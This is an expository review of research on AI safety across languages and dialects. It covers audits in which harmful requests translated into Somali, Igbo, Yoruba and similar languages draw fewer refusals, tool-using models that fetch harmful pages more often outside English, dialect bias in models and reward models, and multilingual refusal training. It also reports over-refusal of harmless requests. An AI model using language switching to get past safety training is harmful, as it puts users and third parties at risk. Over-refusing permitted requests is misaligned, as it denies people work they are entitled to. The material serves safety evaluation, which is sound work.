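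Lee and colleagues discuss two other Korean benchmarks with the opposite result, in which models gave more harmful answers to Korea-specific material. One used prompts written by a language model, and the other added images and new questions about sensitive Korean subjects. Swapping the names in an American request may miss harms particular to Korea.

### Ten African languages and Somali

Azime and colleagues set each of their scenarios in a country where people speak the language. Their prompts are often described as native, but that needs qualifying. The model Grok 3 wrote the scenarios and requests in English, Google's software translated them, and native speakers checked and corrected the result. The English versions keep the same local settings, so the comparison isolates language. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then scored other models' replies from 0 to 100 for how well they handled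 risk and for the quality of their language:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
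| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap runs from 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 44 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the models that write worst in African languages mostly have the widest gaps. Extra training on African languages wasn't enough to close the gap for AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model that scored 55.1 in African languages and 77.4 in English. GPT-5.6 Luna's lead may be partly due to the judge coming from the same developer.

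Somali has 15 to 20 million native speakers. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, took 100 harmful requests from two older English benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, translated them into Somali and ran both versions on four small open models from 2024. Each reply counts as a refusal, as compliance or as unclear, which covers gibberish, the wrong language and answers to some other question. With 100 requests per language, the counts are also percentages:

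| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |

The measured gap depends on whether one counts refusals or compliance. Llama 3.1 8B refused 93 points less often in Somali but complied only 12 points more often. Aya 23 refused 78 points less often and also complied 13 points less often, so it looks much more dangerous in Somali if one counts refusals, but safer if one counts compliance.

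Dahir also asked 50 harmless questions in Somali. Gemma 2 gave helpful answers to 32% of them, and no other model did so for more than 2%. These models barely work in Somali. Only 9 of the 30 Somali replies that counted as compliance were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all 9 came from Gemma 2.

### Requests that involve opening a web page

Many models can now call tools, for instance to fetch a web page. Such a model can refuse a harmful request by declining to fetch the page, or by fetching it and then declining to help. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested both decisions in ten models and seven languages. They used 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a page that would help carry it out. They translated only the request and kept the page, the model's instructions and the tool description in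 English.

On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the others. All ten fetched more often outside English. In the table, the second figure in each pair is the share of scored replies that were harmful once the model had fetched the page:

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion weights | 61.7% / 64.3% | 75.6% / 58.4% | 92.1% / 52.7% |
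| Two open models, 27–31 billion weights | 33.1% / 56.0% | 41.0% / 64.2% | 39.9% / 62.8% |
| Four closed models | 39.1% / 46.5% | 43.7% / 67.2% | 70.9% / 60.7% |

Nawal and colleagues used harmless requests to summarize a page to test whether the models fetch pages more readily in unfamiliar languages, whatever the request. The closed models fetched pages for about 95% of these requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. They were therefore worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo.

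Fetching a page does no harm by itself, so it matters more how often a model both fetched the page and gave a harmful reply. The closed models did both for 17.7% of English requests and for 28.2% to 55.3% of requests in the other six languages. The gap also appeared when the request included no link and only told the model to consult the web. In that case, the closed models called the tool for 14.9% of English requests and for 23.9% to 57.9% of requests in the other languages.

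The language of the answer also affected safety. Nawal and colleagues gave models a request in English and a page in another language, and told them which of the two languages to answer in. Among the closed models, answering in the page's language rather than English raised the share of harmful replies by 12.3 percentage points for Chinese and Hindi. The increase for Igbo and Swahili was only 1.4 points, which is within chance. Safety doesn't simply decline as a language's resources shrink. In simulated groups of agents, the effect of one safety instruction reversed in Japanese, a language with plenty of training text.

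### Why the audits disagree

Llama 3.1 8B appears in all four studies, and their results for it are consistent. It was 17.4 points less safe in MultiJail's low-resource languages, scored 44 points lower in African languages, almost never refused in Somali, and fetched 99.3% of the pages for harmful requests in Igbo, compared with 70.3% in English. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from comparing large, recent models with small or old ones. GPT-4o mini, which refused 1% of Anyanwu and colleagues' Yoruba requests, is both small and old.

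A model's command of a language probably explains part of its safety gap in that language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* tables list each model's general ability score by language, as a percentage of its English score. In the table for 2025 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 78.3% in Swahili and 52.7% in Yoruba. In the table for newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 99.2% in Swahili. If harmful requests get through because a model understands the language poorly, models like Fable 5.2 should have smaller safety gaps.

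Ability can't be the whole explanation, though. Haiku 4.5's score in Chinese was 94.2% of its English score, and it fetched harmful pages about as often in Chinese (23.6%) as in English (21.3%). But once it had the page, 75.7% of its replies in Chinese were harmful, compared with 44.4% in English. Nawal and colleagues found a similar rise across the closed models when they compared only requests that a model had let through in both languages.

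Closed models can also be unsafe. When Faruna tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, with 14 harmful requests, the model's refusal rate fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. In the tool study, the same model fetched every page for harmful requests in Lao and Haitian Creole, compared with 39.5% in English. Closed models also tend to be larger and may have extra filters, so a difference between open and closed models doesn't show that keeping the weights secret matters.

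The age of a benchmark makes a difference too. The five open models in Lee and colleagues' Korean test were also tested on MultiJail, where four of them were slightly safer in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. On the new Korean requests, the five were on average 6.0 points less safe than in English, even though Korean has far more training text than a low-resource language like Javanese. This pattern would be expected if developers had trained their models against the old public benchmark, but the topics and the comparison languages differ as well.

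An old benchmark can also exaggerate the gap. Dahir points out that models may have been trained on the English HarmBench and AdvBench requests, but almost certainly not on his Somali translation. If so, they might refuse the English version partly because it was in their training data. MultiJail doesn't have this asymmetry, because its English requests and their translations are both public.

The contrast between translated and native prompts explains less than it seems to, because the African, Somali and tool-use studies all started from English text, and the African scenarios have the same local details in both languages. Only the Korean study varied the setting separately from the language, and language had a larger effect than setting when requests were disguised. We don't yet know how the models would respond to requests that Yoruba or Somali speakers wrote from scratch about their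 own concerns.

The difference between chat and tool use looks more important. Nawal and colleagues took their harmful requests from HarmBench, so new material can't explain their large effects. A model that declines to explain something in a chat might still agree to open a page about it, especially if its safety training contained few examples of tool use in other languages. Researchers could test this directly by sending the same requests to the same models with and without tools.

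Low-resource languages differ widely from one another. The four closed models in the tool study fetched harmful pages for 55% of requests in Swahili and 73% in Igbo, compared with 39% in English. MultiJail includes Swahili as one of its three low-resource languages but doesn't include Igbo. An audit that tests only the better-supported low-resource languages will find a smaller gap with English.

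### Translation, comprehension and grading

A bad translation can distort the results in either direction. It may lose the harmful meaning, so that answering is harmless, or keep the meaning but lose the wording that would have triggered a refusal. Nawal and colleagues had other models judge whether each translation kept the action, target and intent of the original. When they used only the Igbo requests that passed the strictest check, the rise in fetching fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points. Translation errors could therefore account for some of the effect, but probably not most of it. The team found no suitable native speakers to check the requests, and automatic checks may miss phrasing that is accurate but odd.

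A model can seem safer in a language because it doesn't understand the requests. In the tool study, the small open models gave fewer harmful replies in the four lower-resource languages than in English (52.7% against 64.3%). However, the estimated share of genuine refusals stayed near 25%, while the share of useless replies rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In a separate test, the same models had to summarize each request's goal in English. They were right for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the lower-resource languages, depending on the language.

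An audit can guard against this error by counting useless replies separately, as Dahir did, and by including harmless requests. Determining whether the model recognized the harm requires measuring its activations, as a study of refusal in 23 languages did.

Most audits use another language model as the judge, and judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful replies, $s$ the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as harmful. The audit will then report

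$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

A model might give harmful replies 10% of the time in both English and Yoruba. If the judge flags a share $s$ = 0.95 of harmful replies and $f$ = 0.02 of harmless ones in English, the audit reports a rate of 11.3%. If the shares in Yoruba are $s$ = 0.80 and $f$ = 0.08, it reports 15.2%. The judge's errors alone create a gap of nearly 4 points, larger than the gaps for most models in the MultiJail repeat. Someone who knows $s$ and $f$ for each language can calculate the true rate $p$ from the reported rate $m$ with $p = (m-f)/(s-f)$, but estimating $s$ and $f$ requires speakers of the language to grade replies.

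Lee and colleagues compared 14 judge models with human graders in English and Korean. All but Kanana 2, from the Korean company Kakao, agreed less with the graders on translated Korean than on English. The best panel of three judges for English had an F1 score of 0.88 in English but 0.75 on Korean requests with Korean settings. The team therefore chose a panel that was less accurate in English but more consistent across versions. In the tool study, the main judge agreed exactly with a native speaker on 85% of replies in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. For Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, the only checks were other models and machine translation.

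A model used as a judge may also refuse to classify some replies. Dahir used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to classify 34 of the 800 replies, 22 of them from the Somali half. Dahir labelled those by hand. He had also translated the requests and checked a sample of the judge's labels, and he agreed with all 74 that he could compare. A second Somali speaker would have made that agreement more convincing. Small classifiers that only detect refusals can also be inaccurate. Azime and colleagues found that an existing multilingual one had an F1 score below 70 out of 100, while one they trained on African languages scored above 90.

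### How many prompts an audit needs

Even with perfect translations and judges, a small set of prompts gives a noisy rate. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent requests harmfully, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 requests and a rate of 10%, that is about ±6 points. A language that scores 10% could easily have a true rate of 5% or 15%. To tell 5% from 10% reliably, an audit needs about

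$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times0.95+0.10\times0.90)}{(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

requests in each language. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Using the same requests in both languages can reduce this number, because some requests are easy or hard in any language. Suppose 7% of requests draw a harmful answer only in Yoruba and 2% only in English. The difference is again 5 points, but about 280 pairs would be enough.

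Large gaps can be detected with far fewer test prompts than small ones. From Dahir's 100 pairs, the estimated drop in Gemma 2's refusals is between 31 and 50 points, so the drop is real. His results for each type of harm rest on only 10 to 20 pairs, and he treats them as rough indications. With Faruna's 14 requests, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±26 points. A fall from 90% to 35% is too large to put down to chance at that sample size, but a fall from 90% to 55% is borderline.

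The MultiJail repeat reports gaps of only a fraction of a point. For a model with an unsafe rate of about 22%, the margin of error on the difference between low- and high-resource languages is roughly ±2.5 points, assuming independent replies. The results therefore rule out a 10-point gap for such a model but can't distinguish a gap of zero from one of 2 points.

Small samples also affect worst-group scores, which Yong and colleagues recommend because averages can hide poor results in one language. In earlier results that they recalculated, Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, averaged 69.3 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 to 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 to 70.1).

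However, the worst of several noisy figures tends to look worse than it really is. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 10% in each of ten languages, an audit with 100 requests per language would, on average, find a worst rate of about 15%. Retesting the language with the worst rate, using new requests, would correct for this.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders have to run these audits partly because developers publish little about how safe their models are in each language. Few of the developers in Yong and colleagues' 2025 survey had reported any multilingual safety work, and even those reports can cover few languages. Meta's report on Llama 3 gave adversarial test results for eight languages, six of them high-resource, but other developers have since adapted the model to languages outside that list, such as Indonesian.

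Academic research has the same imbalance. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main conferences and workshops on language processing. For 2020, they counted 6 safety papers on English alone and 1 that covered any other language. For 2024, the counts were 118 and 35. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

More recent disclosures include some results by language. In April, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card's appendix, the model gave harmless replies to 97.84% of harmful single-turn requests overall, with minimal differences among seven named languages, none of them African. Anthropic's ability table for its 2025 models does include Swahili and Yoruba, so a Yoruba speaker could more easily look up how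 well those models answer exam questions in Yoruba than how safely Mythos Preview responds in it.

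## Paired tests of dialect: the same meaning in two varieties of English

A model that answers badly in Yoruba may have learned too little Yoruba. Comparing dialects of English reduces this problem, because large models can usually follow both versions of a sentence. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English. The model solved 91.1% of the standard versions and 88.0% of the African American English versions. If a model treats the two versions very differently, poor comprehension is unlikely to be the whole reason.

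### The design

In the matched-guise test, which linguists have used since 1960, listeners hear one passage in two accents or languages and judge the speaker. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

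They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective $t$ over $n$ pairs is

$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(t \mid \text{dialect}_i)}{p(t \mid \text{standard}_i)}$$

A score of 0 means that the dialect makes no difference on average. A score of 0.18 means that the adjective is about 20% more probable after the dialect version, since $e^{0.18} \approx 1.20$.

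Only the wording differs within a pair, so any difference in the results must come from the wording, though not necessarily from the dialect. A translation can shift the meaning slightly. Program-generated dialect text may contain combinations no speaker would use. Register, or how formal a text is, often changes along with the dialect, so a test might compare slang with formal prose. Hofmann and colleagues checked whether models respond badly to any nonstandard text, and concluded that this couldn't explain their results.

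People who speak different dialects often write about different things, and matching the meaning removes that difference. The team therefore repeated the test with unpaired tweets and got broadly similar results.

### What preference training changed

When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 about African Americans by name, its top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they gave it tweets in African American English without mentioning race, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models they tested convicted the defendant 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English.

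To see what preference training had done, the team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated the top five adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the group | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small rise in the second row could easily be due to chance. By these ratings, human feedback greatly improved the openly stated stereotypes but left those triggered by dialect about the same. However, the comparison is between two finished products, which may differ in ways other than human feedback.

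In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and measured it before and after. In one run, the dialect scores for personality traits rose by 0.175 on average (standard deviation 0.031). Nearly every trait moved by the same amount, so their order hardly changed. When the prompts named race instead, the scores fell by 0.365 on average (standard deviation 0.232), and some traits moved much more than others.

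This supports the earlier finding that dialect associations resist preference training. Llama 3 had linked both the most and the least flattering traits to African American English and the neutral ones to standard English, and this mixed pattern survived the training. Barnhart and colleagues also tried preference data that GPT-3.5 had translated into the dialect, which moved some scores further but didn't change the overall pattern.

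### Newer models and Nigerian English

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on how they describe possible tenants, neighbors and roommates. They compared standard American English with African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. On average, African American English raised the scores of negative adjectives by 0.15 and Pidgin raised them by 0.12, while Nigerian Standard English lowered them by 0.17. The two Nigerian varieties had opposite effects, so a penalty on everything Nigerian would not explain the results.

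Pidgin also raised the scores of positive adjectives in all three settings, so much of its effect may be a general shift in word probabilities and not a stereotype. For roommates, "loud" rose by 0.35 and "quiet" by 0.33. An exception is "foreign", which became more than twice as probable for neighbors. African American English raised the scores of negative adjectives and lowered those of positive ones, as a stereotype would.

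All these effects are small. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect with trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue, the scores changed only a little less. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

How the question is asked can matter more than these averages suggest. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate standard and dialect versions of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, all three rated the standard versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences. When DeepSeek-V3 rated both versions in one prompt, its gaps grew by 52% on average. Asking a model to rank job applicants is more like this side-by-side comparison than like rating each tweet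 separately.

Adding a label such as "AAVE" (African American Vernacular English) made the side-by-side gaps even larger for DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who had found milder stereotypes when the prompt was explicit. But the earlier prompts named a race rather than a dialect, and a model could easily have learned to be careful about race but not dialect.

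They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each African American English tweet the rating it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two varieties shrank for half of the traits. In side-by-side ratings, which the training had not included, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

### Errors in reward models

If a reward model gives the worse of two replies a higher score, preference training pushes the language model toward the worse one.

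In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used fixed rules to convert the prompts and replies from White Mainstream English to African American Language, their terms for the standard variety and the dialect. After the conversion, average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, so the models made nearly a fifth more wrong choices. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model preferred the refusal in the mainstream version but preferred a reply that gave the PIN as "1234" in the dialect version.

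A 4-point drop in accuracy doesn't mean that 4% more replies will be harmful after training. The effect also depends on how large the scoring errors are and how often dialect appears. Mire and colleagues found that dialect is rare in preference datasets. If the training prompts also contain almost none, the reward model's errors on dialect prompts will have little direct effect. The language model's behavior in dialect will then be mostly a side effect of training on mainstream English, much as its behavior in Yoruba is.

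When the prompt was in dialect, all 17 reward models also scored a reply in mainstream English above the same reply in dialect. Training on those scores would steer conversations toward mainstream English. Not every speaker would object. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

The artificial text may explain part of this preference. Every reward model favored mainstream English on the converted texts, but on 2,365 human-written pairs, six did, nine favored the dialect and two showed no clear difference. But those pairs were mostly tweets and had no prompts, so they are a poor match for the replies that reward models normally score.

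### A bias that changes sign

Elle tested ten reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems. Each problem came in two versions, and both had the same correct answer attached. The gap is

$$\Delta r = r(\text{standard problem, answer}) - r(\text{dialect problem, answer})$$

A positive gap means that the reward model scored the standard version higher, and a negative gap means that it scored African American English higher. Across all ten models, the averages by task were:

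| Task | Mean gap |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Math | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The effects are small compared with the spread between problems, and the math figure could be due to chance. The gap also varied between reward models. The mean gap was +0.41 for a model that the Allen Institute for AI had built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and −0.19 for one it had built on the instruction-tuned version, which Meta had trained further to follow requests. Elle did not train any models, so the comparison can't show that instruction tuning caused the reversal.

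Adding a constant to every dialect score would not remove these gaps, because they differ in size and direction across tasks and reward models. The average of the four gaps in the table is about +0.06. Adding 0.06 to every dialect score would leave a gap of +0.37 on algorithms and widen the one on planning from −0.14 to −0.20. Applying the first Llama reward model's correction to the second would change the second's gap from −0.19 to −0.60. Developers would need a separate correction for each task, a way to recognize the task and the dialect, and new measurements for every new reward model.

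A constant penalty might not even need correcting. If a reward model takes $b$ points off every reply to a dialect prompt, the comparison between two replies to that prompt stays the same:

$$(r_A - b) - (r_B - b) = r_A - r_B$$

If the penalty is the same for both replies to a prompt, it cancels when they are compared, so it would matter only if training compared scores across prompts, for instance with the average of a mixed batch. It doesn't cancel if it differs between the two replies. Because Elle attached only one answer to each problem, these gaps don't measure how often a reward model would choose the wrong reply. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues comes closer to measuring that.

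Elle also measured gradients in nine base models, which had not yet had any safety training. The gradients for the two versions of a problem had an average cosine of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Deleting 15% of a problem's characters at random gave 0.36. The positive but lower cosine for dialect suggests that training on standard English helps with the dialect, but less than with other standard text. These gradients come from ordinary text prediction, so gradients from safety training could differ.

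### Dialect, stated identity and safety filters

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how models respond when users state their identity and when users reveal it only through how they write. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. One version of the prompt included the profile "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Another had no profile but began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The Wikipedia text stayed in standard English.

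Qwen never refused. Gemma rarely refused outright, but it often evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt:

| Version | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Profile of a Black man | 630 |
| Profiles of a white man and a Singaporean man, combined | 848 |
| Instruction in African American English, no profile | 116 |
| Instruction in Singlish (Singaporean English), no profile | 16 |
| Instruction in standard English, no profile | 95 |

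Haq and Saldías call the low numbers for dialect a "dialect jailbreak". The last row doesn't support that label for African American English, which drew slightly more evasions than standard English. Adding a profile changed the results most, and the profile of a Black man had the worst effect. Singlish drew fewer evasions than standard English, but its instruction was also worded differently. The requests were not harmful, so the experiment is mainly evidence about over-refusal and gives little reason to think that dialect gets dangerous requests past safety training.

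Older evidence suggests that separate filters raise too many false alarms. Abdullah and Orji describe a 2021 study by Halevy and colleagues in which toxicity detectors flagged African American English more often than equivalent standard English, even after standard debiasing. Developers also use such filters to clean training data. Haq and Saldías cite a 2025 study by Deas and colleagues, which found that these filters remove the dialect disproportionately and that it makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. A filter that over-flags a dialect can therefore leave fewer examples of it for training the next model.

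None of these experiments compared how often a chat model refused the same harmful requests in two dialects. The reward-model tests come closest, but they measure part of the training process, not the replies users get.

### German dialects

Paired dialect tests are rare outside English. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, and *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) covers seven varieties, including Bavarian and Low German. The team took 350 passages from dialect editions of Wikipedia, translated them into standard German with GPT-4o, and had a native speaker correct the translations. They then gave ten models both versions and had them assign each adjective on a list to one of the two writers.

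The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the model assigned every adjective to the writer the stereotype predicts. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 on "uneducated" against "educated". To check whether the models were reacting to apparent typing errors, Bui and colleagues corrupted about half the words in the standard passages. The bias was stronger against real dialect than against the corrupted text, except on adjectives about friendliness.

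The scores are this high partly because the models had to choose a writer for every adjective with both texts in view. Side-by-side comparison enlarged the gaps in English as well. Naming the dialect usually had a stronger effect than showing text written in it, which agrees with the side-by-side results of Kondapally and colleagues. In most comparisons, larger models were more biased than smaller ones from the same family, so making models more capable is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

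Bui and colleagues knew of no earlier work on this kind of bias against German dialects. Their tests cover stereotypes and recommendations, such as which writer should apply for which job. They did not test whether models refuse harmful requests less often in Bavarian, or harmless ones more often.

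## Training trials: which languages are in the data and how much they count

If a safeguard works badly in a language because the training data contained little of it, adding more data in that language should help, and in several training trials it did. But English data alone sometimes worked about as well, and one method made a model safer on average but apparently less safe in Swahili.

### English only, or all twelve languages

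Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful questions in twelve European languages. Each question comes with a refusal and a harmful answer. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer. Ordinary Llama models already refuse most such questions, so the team started from public 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight copies that others had edited to stop refusing.

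Each of the four training sets had 2,889 pairs for every language it included. The table shows the share of harmful test questions that got a harmful answer. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The paper's low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, though all six have far more text than Yoruba.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
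|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Eleven languages, no English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve, balanced | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Balanced training was clearly best for the 70B model. English-only training lowered the rate of harmful answers from above 70% to 19.8% on Slovenian questions and 13.5% on Slovak ones, while balanced training lowered it to 1.5% and 0.7%. Meta's original model gave harmful answers to 7.4% of Slovenian questions, so it was safer for Slovenian speakers than the English-only version.

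Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced training gave the lowest average for both models. Their figures show this only for the 70B model, where balanced training averaged 0.5% over all twelve languages and English-only training averaged 5.1%. For the 8B model, balanced training was the worst of the four at 3.5%, and English-only training gave 2.5%.

The runs differ in the amount of data as well as the language mix. The balanced run had twelve times as many pairs as the English-only run and, because every run made three passes over its data, about twelve times as many updates. A cleaner test would spread 2,889 pairs over the twelve languages, about 241 each. The closest available comparison is between the last two rows, whose training sets are almost the same size. Adding English lowered the 70B model's average from 2.0% to 0.5% but raised the 8B model's from 2.1% to 3.5%.

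The team also trained copies of the 8B model on one language each, with equal amounts of data. Training on English gave the lowest average rate of harmful answers over the twelve test languages, 2.5%, followed by French at 3.5%. Latvian gave the highest, 20.8%. In seven of the eleven other languages, English data worked better than data in the language itself. For example, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian questions after English training, compared with 8.1% after Latvian training.

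Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. But training on English, French or German made the model safer in Polish than training on Czech did, so relatedness can't be the main factor.

### Safe replies in the wrong language

The 8B model's low rates partly reflect replies that many users couldn't read. Before training, it answered 74% of Slovak questions in Slovak. After English-only training, it did so for 23%. The 70B model stayed above 99%. The single-language runs of the 8B model suggest a connection between safety and switching languages:

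| Training language | Harmful answers to Slovak questions | Replies in Slovak |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| English | 3.6% | 23.4% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 48.1% |
| Portuguese | 23.7% | 70.7% |
| Italian | 25.3% | 78.6% |

The 8B model probably switched to English for many of its refusals. The 70B model kept replying in Slovak and Slovenian, so English training could make it safe only by changing what it wrote in those languages, and the training had less effect there. This would explain why English data seemed to be enough for the 8B model but not the 70B model. It is only a hypothesis, and the Latvian run doesn't fit it, with 18.4% harmful answers and 16.0% of replies in Slovak. The two starting models also differed in more than size, because the 8B model was already switching out of Slovak in a quarter of its replies. Scoring only the replies written in the language of the question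 would test the hypothesis directly.

Adding the missing language to the training data doesn't always make a model answer in that language. After training on German alone, the 8B model answered only 17% of German questions in German. Released models can also switch languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B gave almost no harmful answers on RefusEU, but it usually refused with the same English sentence whatever the language of the question.

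Safety scores can count confused replies as safe. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a test of Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful requests that mixed English with another language. About 30% of replies were confused: they were in the wrong language, treated the request as a translation exercise, or made no sense. The model would have scored 96% safe on a measure that only separates harmful from harmless replies, although it refused 66% of the requests. After the model was fine-tuned on harmful English data, the share of confused replies rose to about 44–45%.

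### When English data are enough

Two smaller trials from 2026 had different results. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on safety data in English alone or in English and Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to make the models safer in Italian, and made some worse. Adding Italian wasn't a reliable fix either, since it repeatedly did worse than other remedies. Changing the instructions in the prompt generally helped.

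Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, started from about 1,000 English examples that teach a model to reason about a request before refusing it. The model had 1.5 billion weights and normally reasons in the user's language. These are the average shares of safe replies in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi:

| Training data | StrongREJECT benchmark | JBB benchmark |
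|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

English data alone gave about two-thirds of the total gain on each benchmark. Translating the requests gave most of the rest. Translating the reasoning too added only one or two points, so these results only weakly support Al Sahili's emphasis on translated reasoning. A Llama 3 model did the scoring. Hindi didn't always follow the overall pattern.

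A language's resource class doesn't explain when English training transfers to it. Italian is a high-resource language, yet Wu and Brandao found failures in it, and English-only training left RefusEU's 70B model less safe in Italian than in any other high-resource language (3.7%). The starting model probably matters more. RefusEU's models had learned to refuse before an edit suppressed that behavior. A little English data might restore something that all the languages share, which would be easier than teaching refusal to a model that never had it.

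The kind of harm might matter too. RefusEU uses the same fourteen categories in every language, such as violent crime and fraud, so it barely tests for slurs or extremist groups that only local people would recognize. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) presents software for adding these. It replaces the dangerous words in a harmful English request with placeholders, translates the resulting template, and fills the gaps with either general terms or local groups, places and events. On the paper's main benchmark, local terms made harmful answers less common in five of seven leading models. But with the rest of the wording held fixed, the requests that drew harmful answers with local terms overlapped only 40% to 45% with those that did so with general terms. A test without local harms therefore misses some failures, even though local harms aren't consistently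 harder for models to handle.

Neuwinger and colleagues also trained models on these data in 44 languages. The models improved almost as much in languages left out of the training as in those it included, so a developer may not need data in every language. The trial had no English-only group, however, so it doesn't show how many languages are enough.

### Stratified sampling

RefusEU could give every language equal weight because a model generated as many questions as the team wanted. Developers who depend on human-written data usually have far less in some languages than in others. Stratified sampling lets them choose how often each kind of example appears, instead of letting the amount of available data determine it.

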